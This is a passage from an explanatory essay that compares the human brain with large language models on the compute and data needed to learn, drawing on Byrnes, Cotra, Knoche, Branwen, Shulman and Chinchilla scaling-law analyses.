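That is a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. If all 5 trillion parameters that Patel attributes to a frontier model were active for every token, the model would need 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half the central estimate. But 50 tokens a second is about 15 times faster than people speak, so at the speed of speech the smaller model would need less than 10¹² FLOP/s.

On central figures, the brain uses about 100 times as much compute as this model to run, but only 1/500 as much as Grok 4 to train. This pattern holds for any brain rate between 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Above that range, the brain would take more compute to train than Grok 4, and below it, the brain would also take less compute to run than this model. Byrnes's best guess may fall below the range. His discount of 100 implies 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, and at that rate a lifetime would take at most 10²¹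 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train AlphaStar.

A high estimate of the brain's rate of computation supports the idea that human-like intelligence takes a lot of compute to run. Only a very high estimate supports the idea that it also takes a lot of compute to learn.

### Byrnes's puzzle

The same contrast appears in the ratio of training compute to a year's running compute, which is about 20 for Byrnes's engineer and several hundred million in Karnofsky's estimate for AI. By Karnofsky's estimate, the compute used to train one system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. One possible explanation, which Byrnes mentions without endorsing in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is Carl Shulman's suggestion that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years.

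Training a model can take thousands of times as much compute as running it for a year. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens and then produces 50 tokens a second. It produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so it would take about 6,300 years to produce as many tokens as it trained on. Each token also takes three times as much compute in training as in use, six FLOP per parameter instead of two. Training therefore takes about 19,000 times as much compute as a year of running, or about 190,000 times as much with 100 trillion training tokens. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network, because a larger network takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run.

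The remaining difference is mostly due to data. A model's ratio is higher than a person's because the model is trained on the equivalent of thousands of years of reading, while the person has only 20 years of experience. The ratio also depends on the speed at which the model is assumed to run. At the speed of speech, it would do less work in a year, and its ratio would be about 15 times higher.

Karnofsky's figure is still at least a thousand times higher than the ratio for a model running at 50 tokens a second. One could reach it by extrapolating to future systems and assuming that larger networks will need far more data, or that some skills take much longer to practise than predicting a word. A system that learns to run a company, for example, might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. If so, the figure describes the compute that today's methods would need at a larger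 scale. Byrnes expects human-level AI to use a different method, so the two ratios could both be right.

### Did evolution do the real training?

Natural selection shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Some people argue that this was the main training and that childhood is only a final adjustment. On that view, the 10²⁴ FLOP of a lifetime leave out nearly all of the compute behind human intelligence.

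Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated evolution's compute in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used several quantities from biology as "anchors", possible guides to the compute needed to train such a system. Her evolution anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, with an average nervous system about as simple as a nematode worm's, and arrived at roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is 10¹⁷ times the central lifetime total and 200 trillion times the compute for Grok 4.

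However, 10⁴¹ FLOP measures how much compute evolution's blind search used, not how much it found. Whatever it found had to fit into a genome to reach the next generation. In the lamp puzzle, the learner that lists a million groups and the learner that solves equations reach the same answer, so nobody could tell from the answer how many steps it took. Engineers who find a good learning algorithm by reasoning, or by studying the brain, would not need as much compute as evolution used.

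Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write before training starts, childhood to the training run, and evolution to the research that produced the code. He grants that evolution tuned the brain's architecture and settings, but doubts that this tuning goes beyond "what a small team of programmers could nail down with some trial-and-error". If he is wrong and a newborn already has a lot of knowledge, the compute used in a human lifetime understates what a machine would need if it had to learn that knowledge itself.

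His way of counting is more consistent. The published totals for AI models cover one successful run and exclude the work that led to it. Transformer reports that the large AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. If the brain's total includes evolution, the AI model's total should include those experiments, and arguably the researchers' thinking.

Rare talent raises a similar question on a smaller scale. Byrnes wants to match John von Neumann, and most upbringings don't produce someone that capable. Suppose 10,000 children have to study a board game full-time for one of them to become world champion. Their combined lifetimes would take 10²⁸ FLOP at the central rate, 20 times as much as training Grok 4. But the champion learned nothing from most of the other children's practice. If engineers knew what made the champion's brain different, they could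 build it in from the start and use only one lifetime's compute. Until they know, they may have to run many failed attempts, and the compute for those counts as research rather than learning.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra also used a lifetime as an anchor. She started from the same 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplied it by about 1,000 because she assumed a machine would learn less efficiently than a brain. This gives 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the figure for Grok 4. She doubted this amount would be enough and gave the anchor a weight of 5% in her forecast.

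One of her reasons was that companies could already afford that much compute. She estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. If a lifetime's worth of compute, or even a hundred times that, could produce transformative AI, some well-funded company could have trained it by then, but none had. She also thought the anchor required an implausibly efficient network, one smaller than she expected a human-level system to be and trained on examples lasting only seconds.

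Byrnes answers both points by assuming, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's deep networks and that nobody has yet discovered. In that case, companies could not have used the algorithm, however cheap computing was, and there would be no reason to expect it to need as large a network or as much data as current ones do.

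He also disputes the factor of 1,000. Cotra based it partly on comparisons suggesting that manufacturing an artefact takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its biological equivalent. Byrnes considers this double counting, because Carlsmith's figure in FLOP/s already describes what a computer would need. In his example, a simulated brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on hardware that performs 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as the 20 watts of a real brain. It would be a mistake to multiply that by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, just because human technology is generally less efficient than nature.

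This argument counts against a general penalty for clumsy human engineering, but not against Cotra's other reason for the factor, that present models need orders of magnitude more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Converting synapses to FLOP/s doesn't account for that difference. Byrnes avoids it by assuming an algorithm that learns as the brain does, which would need about as much data as the brain.

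He thinks the factor should be well below 1 after engineers have refined the algorithm for a few years. As in his calculator analogy, direct code can replace a simulation. For example, a single line of code that computes a sine wave could replace 30 neurons that keep up a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. He concludes that training a human-level system from scratch could plausibly cost less than $10 million, where "plausibly" means a probability of more than about 25%. He says he does not exactly believe all the assumptions behind this conclusion.

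Training runs as large as Grok 4's have begun to test Cotra's version of the anchor, which is about existing methods. Each larger run that falls short of an adult's abilities makes that version less likely. These runs don't test Byrnes's version, which is about a method nobody has found, so the failures of existing methods aren't evidence against it. He shows that low-compute training is compatible with everything we see, but evidence that the missing algorithm exists has to come from elsewhere.

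### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, rejects all such anchors. He thinks the compute needed to build a mind falls as the builders learn more about minds, and that nobody can plot that curve. Biology doesn't provide even one point on it, he argues, because biological estimates reflect what natural selection needed, and natural selection works very differently from engineering.

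Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. He says that they also use computation differently, and that comparing them by computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about how they use it.

An earlier forecast gives him some support. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010, bringing human-level AI with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had assumed that the software would come soon after the hardware.

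Yudkowsky expects the evolution total of 10⁴¹ FLOP to be far too high, so he wouldn't treat it as a middle estimate. It is based on the method someone would use if they had no idea how to design a mind, and people usually know more as time passes. His own guesses are very low. Byrnes quotes him as saying that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, but Byrnes says he knows of no written justification for this.

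Cotra's forecast allows for growing knowledge by assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that researchers also replace known methods with ones that use compute differently, rather than only speeding them up. He estimates that a steady halving at that rate would let the techniques of 2006 match those of 2021 with only about fifty times as much compute, which he finds absurd. An average rate of improvement can still be useful for planning, but he is right that it can't predict when a new method will appear or how much compute it will need.

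Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against forecasts than against the claim that learning can take little compute. The brain is proof that a physical system can think on 20 watts, though nobody can work out from that figure when AI will arrive. Similarly, if a brain's lifetime of activity really is equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP, then that much compute is enough to bring a learner to adult competence, provided that it starts with what a newborn has. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can say when engineers will discover how to do this, or whether they will do it the brain's way.

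## The data a child receives and what evolution supplies

A learner needs experience as well as compute. Comparisons between people and language models usually count only words, which are the easiest part of a person's experience to count. If a child's senses deliver far more information than words alone, or if a newborn's brain already contains much of what it needs, the gap in data is smaller than it looks, and the brain's learning algorithm need not be so much better than the models' to account for it.

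### Counting words

The figure of 100 million words by age twelve is rounded up. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, chose it as the limit for a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child receives. They started from a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million over twelve years.

That range comes from daylong recordings of 329 children in and around Denver, aged two months to four years, who wore a small recorder in a pocket. Software counted about 12,700 adult words in an average twelve-hour day, including speech not addressed to the child. At that rate a child hears 4.6 million words a year and 56 million by age twelve. The software left out television and other children, so the true total is higher. The recordings also stop before school and reading begin.

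A later estimate is somewhat higher. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses hand-made transcripts from 42 children to estimate that children hear 561,000 words a month, or 81 million by the age of twelve if the rate stays constant. A child one standard deviation above the median hears 1.71 times as many words as the median child, so about two thirds of children would hear between 47 and 138 million by that age.

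*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range. A 20-year-old who grew up among talkative people and reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words. One who grew up with little talk and no reading may have heard only 30 million. Frank points out that a child who hears so little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

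Among models whose developers publish the size of their training data, Knoche lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 at about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 at 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout at 40 trillion. These datasets contain 11 to 30 trillion words. The smallest has 28,000 times as many words as Frank's keen reader has encountered, and the largest has a million times as many as his 20-year-old exposed to little language. No plausible error in counting children's words would explain a difference this large.

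The words children hear may be better for learning than the words a model is trained on. Frank suggests that conversation helps, because adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. But Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of speech adults address to children varies at least tenfold across cultures and social groups. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* describes a test in a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, where mothers carry their babies on their backs for most of the day. The researchers tracked the gaze of 21 infants, on average eleven months old, to find out which common nouns they recognised. The result in the title suggests that babies can learn their first words largely from overheard talk, but it doesn't show whether they can learn grammar or reasoning that way.

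Children can also choose what to learn about, while a model gets the data its developers give it. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples may need exponentially fewer of them, and Branwen grants in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that this could account for the entire gap. He doubts that it does, because children choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and his mother says he spent weeks steering Mario into the first pit of a video game because he found the death sound funny.

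### What the eyes add

A different reply is that words are a tiny part of what a child takes in. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calculated how much data reaches a four-year-old's brain through the eyes. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours:

2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes per second = 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second

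16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds

2 × 10⁷ × 5.76 × 10⁷ = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He assumed the language model received 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The four-year-old has therefore received about 57 times as much data as the model. Under the same assumptions, a twelve-year-old has received about 170 times as much.

LeCun's estimate of waking hours is reasonable. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) also assumes 4,000 a year, or about 11 a day. But Knoche says LeCun's rate per fibre is much too high, citing measurements by Koch and colleagues (2006). They recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that the roughly one million fibres from a human eye carry about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits per second for each fibre, while LeCun assumes 10 bytes. Knoche also estimates that the second eye adds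 only a fifth more data, since both eyes see nearly the same scene.

| By the age of twelve | LeCun's figures | Knoche's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits/s | 10 bits/s |
| Rate for both eyes | 1.6 × 10⁸ bits/s | 1.2 × 10⁷ bits/s |
| Waking time | 1.7 × 10⁸ s | 2 × 10⁸ s |
| Visual total | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Text corpus | 10¹³ tokens × 16 bits | 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits |
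| Visual total ÷ text | about 170 | about 15 |

Knoche's corpus is four times larger than LeCun's, but he counts 4 bits per token where LeCun counts 16, so their totals for text are the same. He gets 4 bits by taking a token as about four characters and assuming one bit per character, because English spelling and phrasing are predictable. The ratio falls from 170 to 15 because he estimates less data from the eyes. If he counted 16 bits per token, as LeCun does, his ratio would be only 4.

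If we count text by its information content, we should count vision the same way, and Knoche does so only in part. Koch's figure excludes some of the redundancy in what the eye sees, but it still includes repetition over longer periods, as Knoche acknowledges. Someone who spends an hour in front of a screen sees almost the same room throughout. Branwen calls the raw bitrate of the senses meaningless for this reason. He notes that current models reduce an image to a few hundred or a thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn to handle images well.

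Knoche thinks a child's senses would supply at least as much data as a leading text corpus, even when counted in the tokens of a model that handles images. Branwen's figures make this doubtful. A child is awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds by the age of twelve. To reach 40 trillion tokens in that time, the child would have to take in 200,000 tokens a second, or 200 new pictures at 1,000 tokens each. At one new picture a second, the total is only 2 × 10¹¹ tokens. Depending on the unit, then, a child receives either 15 times as much data as the corpus contains or 1/200 as much. The second figure could be too low, because image tokens may leave out details that a child uses. Neither figure measures how much there is to learn from what a child sees.

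The comparison also leaves out the pictures and video on which many models train. In a comment on Knoche's essay, Byrnes says that anyone who counts what people see should count this material too. He doesn't know how much there is but guesses that it is a lot. Knoche's visual total is 300 terabytes, or about 3 billion pictures of 100 kilobytes each. Public collections of several billion captioned pictures have existed since 2022. A model trained on one of these has received roughly as many bytes of images as a twelve-year-old, though as unconnected stills. Branwen adds that training on several kinds of data has not much changed how fast models improve with more data, and that models trained only on text encode a good deal of visual knowledge.

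Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which any known general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of video, virtual worlds and books, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. If machines lacked only a rich childhood, the algorithm should then drive competently. Byrnes is confident that no existing algorithm could do this, because this approach would have been much easier than what the self-driving companies did. Knoche attributes the problem to network size as well as missing ideas, because a network that learned this way might not fit on a car's computer.

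### Growing up without sight or hearing

Byrnes and Branwen argue, without citing studies, that the abilities of blind and deaf people show human intelligence does not depend on a large quantity of sensory data. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and that sight and hearing together make up more than 99.5%. Yet in his view, people born blind and deafblind people are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. Branwen concedes that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, but says their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal.

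Byrnes's percentages matter to this argument, and he says he didn't double-check them. Knoche guesses that sound, touch and the other senses together might add as much information as vision. If so, a blind child would still receive 15 times as much information as the text corpus contains, and we could learn little from the child's success. If Byrnes's percentages are right, a blind child receives less than a sixth as much as the corpus contains, and a deafblind child less than a twelfth.

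The claim is well supported for blindness. *Language and Experience* (1985), by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes blind children who learned to speak at close to the usual pace. One of them even had a sensible meaning for "look". When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads.

The evidence from deafblind people is weaker. Helen Keller, the best-known case, earned a university degree, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. By then, at Knoche's rate and 4,000 waking hours a year, her eyes had delivered about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than the whole text corpus. Many other deafblind adults were born deaf and lost their sight later. When people lack both senses from birth, common causes such as rubella during pregnancy can also damage the brain, so poor outcomes don't show what the missing data would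 have contributed.

Keller made little progress with language until she was almost seven, when a teacher began to spell words into her hand. Fingerspelling carries only a few letters a second, a tiny fraction of the data an eye delivers, yet it gave her access to almost everything she later learned. Some bits are far more useful than others, and those in language seem to be among the most useful, so it is hard to treat vision as a substitute for the trillions of words that children never hear.

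### What fits in a genome

Frank's list of possible explanations begins with evolution. Some developmental psychologists think infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. Others think that the brain's structure only constrains learning so that such knowledge emerges quickly. On either view, something has to pass from parent to child in the genome, and a genome is small. The human one has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four letters and so holds two bits:

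3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Only part of the genome concerns the brain. Even if all of it were text, at 4 bits per token, it would hold about 1.1 billion words, which is the total that eleven children hear by the age of twelve. Llama 4 Scout's training corpus holds the total that 300,000 children hear by that age. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything close to the difference between the data a child hears and the data the model is trained on.

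The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Recording which of 10¹¹ neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list for 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The nematode has only 302 neurons, so a full list of their connections would fit easily in its genome. The human genome has to rely on general rules instead, and a single rule, such as that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another type, can produce millions of connections.

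Zador nevertheless thinks evolution supplies most of what animals can do. A foal walks within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. In his view, AI researchers overrate learning within a lifetime and should look for the wiring rules that let animals start so well prepared.

A short prior can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In the lamp puzzle, one sentence of prior knowledge cut the demonstrations needed from a million to about twenty. So the size of the genome limits how much information evolution can pass to a newborn, but not how much experience that information can replace. This is also encouraging for anyone hoping to build an efficient learner, because whatever evolution found takes up less space than many computer programs. It may still be hard to find, since evolution's search took an estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP.

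Apart from what culture supplies, people's advantage over other primates has to be encoded in even less genetic information. Branwen stresses that the genomes are very similar and that the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. About 1% of the letters differ where the human and chimpanzee genomes can be matched up. A list of those letters and their positions would take up a few tens of megabytes, and many of the differences have nothing to do with the brain.

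A genome could also easily carry a learning rule, which determines how a synapse changes with experience. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how each parameter should change. Brains almost certainly use a different rule, which might explain their advantage. But researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since 1949, and according to Branwen these at best perform about as well as backpropagation. Knoche explains that these rules have to cope with noisy cells that can communicate only locally, a problem GPUs don't have. Researchers may not have guessed the brain's actual rule yet.

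### Innate rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. The reward function, which defines what counts as a reward, can be very short compared with the skills it produces. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast in 2025 that people might learn from so little data because the genome contains a good set of reward functions. In Knoche's account of the argument, these include hunger, pain, social signals, curiosity and surprise. They determine what a child spends its time learning and may help its brain learn more from each experience.

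The idea fits the genomic bottleneck. A reward for looking at faces, for instance, might take few instructions to build, but a baby with that reward will get thousands of hours of experience with its caregivers.

Knoche thinks the best evidence comes from curiosity. In some video games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a system that learns only from its score rarely begins to learn. Two game-playing systems, Never Give Up and Agent57, received an additional reward for reaching new situations. With this reward, Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a widely used Atari test set. This shows that an extra reward can make a task learnable, but not that the system learned as quickly as a person, because a final score doesn't measure how much practice came before it.

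Even if Marblestone is right, engineers still have to find the rewards, and nobody has a complete list of them. Knoche expects that engineers can rediscover simple ones like curiosity, but that recreating the ones evolution tuned to the details of human life would take considerable compute.

Byrnes has written a lot about innate rewards, mainly because they might determine what an AI would want. But as Knoche reads him, he doesn't think they explain much of the difference in data, which he attributes mostly to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning. In his view, a current system with a perfect copy of human drives would try to learn the same things as a child but would still need far more experience to learn them. Branwen's weeks with Mario fit this view better than they fit Marblestone's, because a child's drives can lead to hours of worthless practice, and the child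 still learns faster than the machine.

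## What scaling laws say about large networks and little data

A child's brain is also 20 times as large as the frontier model Patel describes, if each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter. Larger networks learn more from each example, which *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls one of the most universal patterns in the field. Size alone might therefore explain why the brain needs so little data.

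Different constraints shaped the sizes of AI models and brains. For AI developers, adding either parameters or data takes more compute, and text has been plentiful. An animal can't get more experience than its lifespan allows, but it can grow a larger brain if it finds enough food. Knoche concludes that evolution produced an enormous network that learns from very little data. He calls this a terrible way to reduce error for a given amount of compute, but the best strategy for a learner with little data.

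### The formula

The idea can be tested against a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published in 2022. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured on a logarithmic scale. A model with error L does as badly as one that guesses among e^L equally likely tokens. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error due to limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error due to limited data. The constants A and B set the scale of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

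Hoffmann's published constants were slightly wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their main fit leaves out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, which the formula describes badly.

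| | Hoffmann's fit | Besiroglu and colleagues | The same, with the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 1.89 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 463.3 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.345 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.452 |
| Data saved by infinite size, in the example below | 5.2 times | 7.4 times | 12 times |

With the constants in the middle column, the best use of a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's other two methods gave a similar ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various changes and confirmed its guidance.

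### What a brain-sized network would save

Hoffmann's team followed the 20-token rule when they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters, on 1.4 × 10¹² tokens. The refitted formula predicts its error as:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

A network with 1.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse by Knoche's count, would have a size term of only 0.0057, so its data term could rise to 0.1510 before the total exceeded Chinchilla's. It would therefore match Chinchilla's total with 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens, 6.7 times fewer than Chinchilla needed. But training it would take 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 320 times Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ and more than a third of what Grok 4 took.

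An even larger network would help very little. With infinitely many parameters, the scaling law's size term disappears, but the network still needs 1.9 × 10¹¹ tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, which is 7.4 times fewer than Chinchilla was trained on. A twelve-year-old has heard about 100 million words, or 130 million tokens, which is over 10,000 times fewer than Chinchilla's training data.

Extra size can cut the data requirement by at most about the same factor for compute-optimal models of any size. The best split of compute always keeps the size term at β/α times the data term, so a network of unlimited size, which has no size term, would reach the same loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data. That factor is about 7 with the refitted exponents, so Patel's estimate of about tenfold is roughly right.

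Network size can explain much more of the need for data when a developer has to use a small network. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which Knoche calculates is enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If the formula for text applied to driving, no amount of data would bring such a network below the error that a brain-sized one reaches with about 6 × 10¹¹ tokens. Knoche thinks small size is probably a main reason self-driving systems need so much data, but it can't be the reason the largest language models do.

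The formula also predicts that a brain-sized network trained only on what a child hears would be poor at predicting text. With 130 million tokens, its error would be about 4.07, which is as bad as guessing among nearly 60 equally likely tokens. Chinchilla's error is equivalent to guessing among about 7. Even a network with 70 million parameters, the smallest size Hoffmann trained, should do better than the brain-sized network if it is trained on 5 billion tokens.

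### How far to trust the formula

A child may be a poor predictor of text too. Branwen points out that even small language models such as GPT-2, from 2019, seem to predict the next token better than people do, yet people greatly outperform them on real tasks. People therefore don't achieve a low loss L with so little data, and the formula doesn't measure the abilities in which they are ahead.

The brain-sized network is also about 10,000 times larger than the largest network Hoffmann's team used to fit the formula, and about 2,000 times larger than Chinchilla. In the example, it is trained on about one token for every 700 parameters, and with a child's data only about one for every million. The five runs that the formula fits badly had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models in such runs had errors up to 70% higher than models trained with similar compute. Besiroglu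 and colleagues don't know why. If the same happens with larger networks, extra size might save even less data than the formula predicts. But including the five runs in the fit raises the maximum predicted saving from 7.4 times to 12 times, so the formula is unreliable in this range.

A revised law suggests that the true saving is smaller. Hoffmann's formula assumes that adding parameters reduces the error by the same amount however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined more than 500 training runs and found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power:

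L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. In their two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula was clearly more accurate where network size and data were most out of balance. In the Chinchilla example, the constants from one set of runs imply that an infinitely large network would need about five times less data, while those from the other imply only about two times less. But on Hoffmann's original measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula was no more accurate than the old one. Their largest model had 25 billion parameters, so applying this law to the brain also means extrapolating far beyond the sizes they tested.

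All these constants come from networks that learn by backpropagation and, in Hoffmann's case, saw each text only once. Experiments that repeat the data or combine several networks have further reduced the amount of data needed. A different learning rule could also have different exponents, and small changes in these greatly affect how much data a network needs. If β were 0.51 instead of 0.37 and the other constants stayed the same, a brain-sized network would reach Chinchilla's error with the 130 million tokens a child hears. So the formula shows that size can't explain the gap if brains learn as these networks do, but it doesn't rule out a better method that needs little data.

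### Is the brain undertrained?

The researcher Carl Shulman uses the same scaling law to explain why people train so briefly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says it would be optimal for a human-sized brain to have "many millions of years of education". The 20-token rule gives 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens for 1.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters. By Patel's estimate, a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, so reaching that total would take 15 million childhoods, or about 300 million years. If a child also takes in one picture a second at 1,000 tokens each, the time falls to roughly 200,000 years.

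Animals can't learn for that long because they are likely to die first. Shulman imagines a small animal with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If it spends 30 months growing up instead of three, its chance of living to use what it has learned falls by a factor of about a thousand. A company can train a model for ten times as long by paying about ten times as much. Shulman concludes that animals are systematically undertrained compared with how we would train AI.

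This could explain much of the difference between Karnofsky's ratio of training to running compute and the ratio of 20 for a human engineer. It doesn't explain why people are so capable after so little training. Being undertrained is a handicap, and Shulman says brains are more efficient than our models despite it. If he is right, the brain's learning algorithm has to be better than ours.

In a note added in June 2023 to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says there is probably some truth in the argument but doubts that it is most of the explanation. First, he thinks the brain's memory capacity is much too small. At 8 bits per parameter, his later limit of 100 gigabytes would hold 10¹¹ parameters, which call for 2 × 10¹² training tokens. That is still 10,000 times as many as Patel's adult takes in, but only about ten times as many as a twelve-year-old takes in if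 pictures count. Byrnes's later view that learning requires spare capacity also weakens his objection about memory.

He also thinks the argument fits badly with the way people's skills level off, since an undertrained learner should keep improving with practice, though he admits that other changes with age make this evidence hard to interpret. Finally, he sees no reason to expect the cortex to follow even roughly the same scaling law as transformers, the type of network behind current language models. This is his strongest objection because it applies to any use of the formula on brains.

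Byrnes concedes in his comments on Knoche's essay that the idea that the brain is an extremely large language model "hangs together". He rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

### Branwen's proposal

Branwen thinks size matters, but only with a different way of training. He starts from an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network trained on a simple arithmetic problem soon memorised all the training examples but still got nearly every new one wrong. After much more training on the same examples, it sometimes began to solve new ones too, because it had found a general method.

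Branwen suggests that ordinary training stops at the first kind of solution, a collection of memorised facts and shortcuts that gives low error on familiar material. The network has to move far from this solution to reach the general method. The large updates of a high learning rate can dislodge it, and having far more parameters than the data requires gives it a smooth path to a better solution. He proposes alternating between high and low learning rates, so that the network explores and then consolidates what it has found. He compares the resulting bursts of error to the stages of childhood, in which children often make many mistakes just before they master something new.

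This would also explain why people remember so little of what they read, since parameters that keep changing can't hold exact text. But he notes a problem with his emphasis on size. If large networks learn faster, animals with large brains should grow up quickly, yet intelligent primates, whales, elephants and birds tend to have long childhoods.

Branwen would train a network of more than 10 trillion and possibly more than 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million carefully chosen, varied words. One pass through that text with 100 trillion parameters would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, so the compute used for GPT-4 would be enough for about 260 passes. Training a brain-sized network therefore doesn't necessarily take a lot of compute. The one in the worked example needs so much because it has to be trained on 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens. The compute for Branwen's network would depend on how many passes it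 needed, and grokking can take hours of training even on toy problems.

He proposes to test the idea first on arithmetic, where language models in 2024 still made odd mistakes. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and train small models in many ways, looking for a training method that increases the exponent at which error on those problems falls. A model trained this way might do worse than an ordinary one at first but would eventually overtake it. The researchers would then look inside the model to check that it had learned a real method of calculation. Similar training should also make image classifiers harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture.

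Branwen knows of essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on large ones trained with alternating learning rates. He blames Hoffmann's result, which gave developers a reason to stop enlarging their models, and he expects early attempts to look like failures because the benefit comes so late. There is no direct evidence yet that the method works on language, which fits his description of it as "unlikely".

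## Experiments in training language models on limited text

Nobody has trained a network of the size Branwen proposes on only as many words as a child encounters. But researchers have trained many smaller ones on about that much text to find out how much a network can learn from a fixed amount. They often express the result as a data multiplier, which is how many times as much text an ordinary network would need to match a new method. They work this out by training ordinary networks on increasing amounts of text. If an ordinary network needs 400 million tokens to match what a new method achieves with 200 million, the method's data multiplier is 2.

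A data multiplier leaves out the extra compute a method uses, which can rise much faster than the benefit. A method that saves data by using more compute may suit a developer who has run out of text, but it does little to support the claim that a learner could need very little of either.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a text is to train on it several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with networks of up to several billion parameters. They found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same number of tokens of new text. Returns then diminish, and after about 40 passes further repetition adds very little.

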